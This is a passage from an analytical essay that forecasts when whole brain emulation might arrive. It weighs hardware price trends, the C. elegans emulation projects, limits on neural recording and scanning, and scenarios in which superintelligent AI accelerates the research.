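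Three years is also a short record for a forecast of several decades. In Epoch AI's data, performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A tenfold improvement takes about 40 years at the first rate and about 3.3 years at the second. Extrapolating the first rate would put the spiking date more than a century away, while extrapolating the second would put it a decade away.

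A more serious problem for emulation is that most of the recent gain comes from tensor cores. At Epoch AI's price of $30,000 for an H100 in 2023, general-purpose speed per dollar rose by only about 6 percent between that chip and Rubin in 2026.

Simulations that need 64-bit precision may do no better. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that 64-bit performance in NVIDIA's leading chips peaked in 2022 and has since declined. Among GPUs with few 64-bit units, speed per dollar grew by 4.9 percent a year over the long run, a rate at which a tenfold gain takes about 48 years. A project that needed 64-bit precision would buy other chips, such as AMD's, which are much faster at 64-bit arithmetic. Still, no single measured rate for "computing" applies to every kind of emulation.

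A simulation should reflect the fact that distant prices are harder to predict than near ones. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a steady trend. Each year's surprise becomes part of the next year's starting point, so errors accumulate. In the simplest version of their model, a forecast τ years ahead, made from m yearly changes, has an error variance of

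K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly surprises. The first term comes from future surprises. The second comes from not knowing the true growth rate, and it increases with the square of the wait. With 20 years of data, extending a forecast from 20 to 80 years makes the typical error about 3.2 times as large, whatever the value of K.

Farmer and Lafond tested the approach by making forecasts from past data for 53 technologies and comparing them with what happened. A version that let one year's surprise affect the next described the errors well. But they note that studies of computing suggest a constant exponential may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. At Epoch AI's central rate, the 17-year wait for a spiking emulation is well within that limit, but the 58-year wait for a metabolome emulation exceeds it.

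## When computing is not the last thing to arrive

An emulation arrives once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready, so the price of computing affects the arrival date only if the hardware is ready last. Otherwise, a higher computing requirement only delays the hardware while the project is still waiting for scanning or neuroscience.

Take a project with $1 billion for computing, and assume the roadmap's commodity rate of 6.4 years per order of magnitude. It can already afford the spiking level. It could afford the roadmap's compartmental figure in 2049 and the metabolome figure in 2068. The arrival dates then depend on when the scan and the neuroscience are both ready:

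| Scan and neuroscience ready | Spiking | Compartmental | Metabolome | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2040 | 2049 | 2068 | 28 years |
| 2060 | 2060 | 2060 | 2068 | 8 years |
| 2075 | 2075 | 2075 | 2075 | None |

In the last row, a difference of seven orders of magnitude in computing has no effect on the date.

Taking the latest of several dates also makes a forecast later than any of the individual forecasts. Suppose the hardware, the scan and the neuroscience each have a 50 percent chance of being ready by 2060. If the three are independent, the chance that all are ready by then is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. For an even chance of an emulation by 2060, each would need a 79 percent chance. A forecaster who quotes the latest of the three medians is therefore too optimistic, unless the three dates tend to be early or late together.

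### A worm with all the computing it needs

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how long emulation can take to arrive after computing becomes cheap. It has about 300 neurons and, in the first complete wiring diagram, about 5,000 chemical synapses. Using the earlier computing requirements for neurons with five compartments, a real-time model needs about 1.4 × 10^9 FLOP/s, which cost about $600 in 2007 at the roadmap's prices. A modern computer could also handle more detail. Scaled down by the number of synapses, the roadmap's metabolome figure is 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than half of what one Rubin GPU provides.

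Researchers published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986 and have since mapped about ten more worms, but nobody has yet built a model that behaves like a worm in more than a few respects. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the two best-known attempts, OpenWorm and BAAIWorm. OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling. Electrical recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers borrowed values from other animals. BAAIWorm, from 2024, covers 136 of the worm's neurons and moves its simulated body towards a chemical in a zigzag. Its builders checked five neurons against electrical recordings and set the parameters of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions.

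Both projects were short of measurements. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons for minutes at a time, partly because the worm moves. According to Schons, its head is 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second. No simulation includes neuropeptides, although researchers have matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors. Pooling data from many animals is also difficult, because 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age.

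Simeon and colleagues offer a rough measure of how much data is missing. They trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the worms' future brain activity, and the predictions worked for up to about 20 seconds. If accuracy keeps improving with data at the same rate, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from around 8,400 worms. Their networks contain no biology, so a good biological model might need less data.

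The worm is an awkward test case because many of its neurons use graded voltages instead of spikes, and it relies heavily on signals outside synapses. Recordings of larval zebrafish cover about 80 percent of the brain, even though the fish has over 300 times as many neurons as the worm. Few people have worked on simulating the worm, and OpenWorm listed only about 125 contributors after a decade. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* accepts that more than 25 years of attempts have had little success, but argues that current technology finally makes the task possible.

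In Sandberg's model, the neuroscience takes 40 years or more in about a fifth of scenarios. The worm still hasn't been emulated 40 years after its wiring diagram appeared. But Sandberg counts from the start of large-scale research, which arguably has never begun for the worm. The worm is therefore good evidence that cheap computing and a wiring diagram aren't enough, but we can't infer much from it about how long a well-funded project would take. It also doesn't settle how much detail an emulation needs, because modellers can't tell whether their equations are too simple while so many of the numbers in them are guesses.

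### What the lack of a human emulation implies

El Capitan is faster than the 10^18 FLOP/s that the roadmap gives for the spiking level, but nobody has the scan needed to emulate a human brain. The lack of a human emulation is therefore only weak evidence against that level. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. They have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The human-scale simulations in Shanghai and Shenzhen used estimated or random connections, so we can learn almost nothing about spiking neurons from their failure to act like a person.

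Bayes' rule shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose a forecaster gives the spiking level a weight of 25 percent, and let q be the chance that somebody would have built an emulation by now if that level were enough. For simplicity, assume that no finer level could have succeeded yet. The lack of an emulation then changes the weight to

0.25 × (1 − q) / (1 − 0.25 × q)

Without a scan, q is close to zero. Even if q were 1 percent, the weight would fall only to 24.8 percent. If scans and good neuroscience had been available for years and q were 90 percent, the weight would fall to 3.2 percent. Faster supercomputers won't make the lack of an emulation much more informative until the other requirements are in place.

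### Data as the main constraint

Zanichelli and colleagues call current models "severely data-constrained". Very few datasets combine a wiring map with recordings from the same animal, and recordings alone are often consistent with many different sets of parameters. Schons agrees that collecting the data needed to set those parameters is harder than storing or running the model.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recordings has risen by about two orders of magnitude since 2008, or one every 8.5 years. The largest recordings sample about a million neurons around 20 times a second. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would require a data rate 2.8 orders of magnitude higher for a mouse and 5.9 higher for a human. At the past rate of progress, recordings would reach those levels in about 2049 and 2075.

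The human date is not a serious forecast, because the obstacles are physical and ethical. Light doesn't penetrate deep into the brain, electrodes damage it, and the best optical methods require genetically modified neurons. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, thinks recording a whole human brain may be centuries away or impossible.

Researchers hope to get around this by inferring a neuron's activity from its structure, much as Kording and colleagues propose. They would train a model on small blocks of brain that they had both recorded and scanned. One encouraging finding is that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex predicts its strength. Schons calls the general approach unproven and suggests spending $50 million to $100 million over two to ten years to test it. If it fails, researchers may have no obvious way to get the missing data for large brains.

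### Schons's dates

Schons estimates that a first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. Researchers would first have to emulate a brain of fewer than a million neurons, probably a zebrafish larva's or a fruit fly's, which he expects to take three to eight years and cost about $100 million. A mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion. He expects the human emulation to be generic, because its builders will probably have to combine data from many brains. Emulating a particular person, including their memories, would be a further step.

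Schons puts the error on his date for human brain emulation at 20 to 50 years, mostly toward later dates. In his guide, the late 2040s are the optimistic projection, and the conservative one falls between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. So a forecaster should put the late 2040s near the early end of a distribution, not in the middle. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) gave November 2073, about halfway between Schons's optimistic date and his latest one.

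If the small-brain step has a 70 percent chance of success and human emulation depends on it, a forecaster has to multiply every later probability by 0.7.

Schons leaves hardware out of his list of priorities because he expects the AI industry to develop it anyway. This is reasonable for some levels of detail. He places his target between levels 5 and 7 of the roadmap. If computing improves tenfold every 6.4 years, a project spending $10 billion on it could afford the roadmap's estimated requirement for a compartmental model in 2043, for the metabolome in 2062 and for the proteome in 2068. Computing for a compartmental model would therefore be ready by the late 2040s, but waiting for enough to simulate the metabolome or proteome would delay him by more than a decade.

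The team behind the 2025 report also published a calculator called the Guesstimator, which *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) offers for estimating the costs and timelines of emulation projects. A separate budget template covers wiring diagrams. For a mouse, its inputs include:

- a brain volume of 500 cubic millimetres and 70 million neurons
- a five-year project with $50 million for microscopes
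- storage prices, compression, and backup copies
- 1,000 H100 GPUs
- the cost of proofreading, in which people correct the software's errors in tracing neurons
- employment costs of $150,000

Proofreading makes the largest difference to the cost. If software could do nearly all of it, a project that mapped several mice could spend less than $50 million on each, compared with earlier estimates of $7 billion to $21 billion for a single mouse. That figure doesn't include running an emulation.

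### More detail means more scanning and more experiments

Even when computing isn't the last requirement, the level of detail can change the date by making the scan and the neuroscience harder.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, with components costing $1 billion to $2 billion. The estimate assumes expansion microscopy, in which technicians swell the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses. Fluorescent labels show four to six kinds of protein in each imaging pass, and current methods can reach about 20 kinds by repeating the process. If a model needed 100 kinds, imaging five per pass would take 20 passes, so the project would need either 20 years or 20 times as many microscopes.

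Finer structures also take longer to image. Schons notes that gap junctions might require a resolution of a few nanometres. Going from 15 nanometres to 5 would multiply the number of points in the image by 27.

More labels can save money, though. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, gives each neuron a random combination of 20 proteins, which works like a barcode. Software can then match pieces of the same neuron without tracing it through every image, and people have much less to proofread. A project could also measure some proteins in a few cells of each type and infer them in the rest. The cost of a scan therefore tends to rise with the level of detail, but probably not proportionally.

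The cost of finding the rules by which neurons change is harder to estimate. The memo describes experiments in which researchers grow a neuron, stimulate it, preserve it after a set time and measure its molecules. Each neuron gives only one result, because the measurement destroys it. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

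Each chemical added to the model can multiply the number of experiments. For example, 100 types of neuron, 100 patterns of input and 100 waiting times would make a million combinations. Adding two chemicals at ten concentrations each would raise that to 100 million. Researchers wouldn't need to test every combination if the rules turned out to be simple, but they can't assume that in advance.

### Independent and linked inputs

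Sandberg's 2014 model doesn't include these links. The emulation level it draws determines only the computing requirement. Scanning and neuroscience share a starting date, which makes them somewhat dependent on each other, but neither takes longer for a proteome emulation than for a spiking one. This conflicts with the paper's conditions, which include a scanner that works at the necessary resolution. Sandberg does suggest adding feedback between scanning and neuroscience, since progress in one is likely to speed up the other.

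A small example shows what would change if the readiness of the scan and the neuroscience depended on the level of detail. It uses the earlier weights of 25 percent for the spiking level, 50 percent for the compartmental level and 25 percent for the metabolome level, with a budget of $1 billion. It assumes a 25 percent chance that the scan and the neuroscience are both ready in 2045, a 50 percent chance that this happens in 2060 and a 25 percent chance that it happens in 2075.

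With independent inputs, any level can occur with any of these research dates. With linked inputs, the spiking level always occurs with 2045, the compartmental level with 2060 and the metabolome level with 2075. The probabilities of the levels and of the research dates are the same in both cases. The last column keeps the link but moves the research date for the metabolome level to 2095.

| Emulation by | Independent | Linked | Linked, metabolome research takes until 2095 |
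|---|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 6% | 25% | 25% |
| 2049 | 19% | 25% | 25% |
| 2060 | 56% | 75% | 75% |
| 2068 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2075 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 2095 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Linking the inputs mainly raises the chance of an early date. If spiking neurons are enough, the project needs less computing and its research goes faster, whereas independent draws often pair a simple model with slow research. The 90th percentile stays at 2075 because the slowest research takes until then either way.

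The last column moves the late end instead. It is the better guide if a forecaster estimated the research time with an electrical model in mind and molecular detail would take longer than any time in that estimate. In that column, the 90th percentile moves to 2095, while the chance of an emulation by 2060 stays at 75 percent.

The link also changes which requirement comes last. Computing is last in 31 percent of the independent cases and in none of the linked ones. Sandberg found that computing was last in 56 percent of scenarios, and that share would probably fall if finer levels of detail also took longer to research. The level of detail would still affect the date, and in the linked example it determines the date completely, through the research it requires.

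### AI as a shock to every input

AI could speed up chip design, scanning and neuroscience at the same time. A simulation that draws the three dates independently will rarely produce three early dates together. AI's effect could be very large, so it's better to model it explicitly.

The memo considers what would happen if superintelligent AI appeared tomorrow. Analysis and proofreading would cost almost nothing, but some physical work would remain:

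| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Find and check the rules by which neurons compute and change | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan, emulate and test at least one mouse | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

The steps mostly have to happen in this order, so they add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo's summary gives a total of about six months at the very optimistic end and easily more than twelve. Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and chemical preparation of a brain takes several weeks. The optimistic figure assumes everything works the first time and the project spends around $10 billion on equipment.

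Even 20 months could be too short. A three-month scan would need about 64,000 microscopes, and building them would add to the delay. Testing whether an emulation stays normal over a year of experience would take more than two months at the memo's top speed of about five times real time. A cautious project might also emulate a monkey before a person. A delay of one to five years seems a safer assumption than six months.

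Schons is more sceptical about AI. He expects it to help enormously with some steps, but doubts that the gains will multiply along a chain of dozens of interdependent steps. Suppose a 25-year programme contains 20 years of work that AI can do ten times faster and five years of laboratory work that it can't speed up. The programme would then take seven years, or five if AI did its share instantly.

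The memo's author largely agrees with Schons about progress before such AI exists. The memo reaches a much shorter time afterwards by assuming superintelligence and enough money to do the laboratory work in parallel. Which assumption applies is a question about AI, so a forecaster can give the fast case its own branch:

P(T ≤ t) = p × P(T ≤ t | fast AI research) + (1 − p) × P(T ≤ t | ordinary research)

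The fast branch needs its own probability that emulation never happens. The memo argues that AI would do almost any mental work far more cheaply than emulations could, so people might lose interest in building them. Metaculus forecasters gave only a 1 percent chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. Emulation will therefore probably have to compete with AI for money and attention.

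Suppose p is 60 percent. In the fast branch, superintelligent AI arrives in 2030, 2035, 2040 or 2045 with equal probability, and an emulation follows two years later if anyone builds one. The ordinary branch uses the linked dates of 2045, 2060 and 2075.

| Emulation by | Ordinary branch only | Both branches, half of fast cases build one | Both branches, all fast cases build one |
|---|---|---|---|
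| 2035 | 0% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 2045 | 25% | 32.5% | 55% |
| 2060 | 75% | 60% | 90% |
| 2075 | 100% | 70% | 100% |

If everyone in the fast branch builds an emulation, the median moves from 2060 to 2045. If only half do, the median stays at 2060, but both early dates and "never" become more likely. Increasing the delay after superintelligence from two years to five would matter less than changing the share that build one. Raising that share from half to all increases the chance of an emulation by 2045 from 32.5 to 55 percent. With the longer delay, the chance in the half-built case would stay at 32.5 percent, because three of the four fast dates would still fall by 2045.

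Fast research can also make computing the last requirement again. The memo cites a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. At an H100's full general-purpose speed, they would together provide at most 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. An emulation with five compartments per neuron needs about 0.2 percent of that total. The roadmap's compartmental figure is one and a half times the total, and its metabolome figure is about 1,500 times the total. A coarse emulation could follow superintelligence within a few years, but one with molecular detail might have to wait for much better chips or algorithms.
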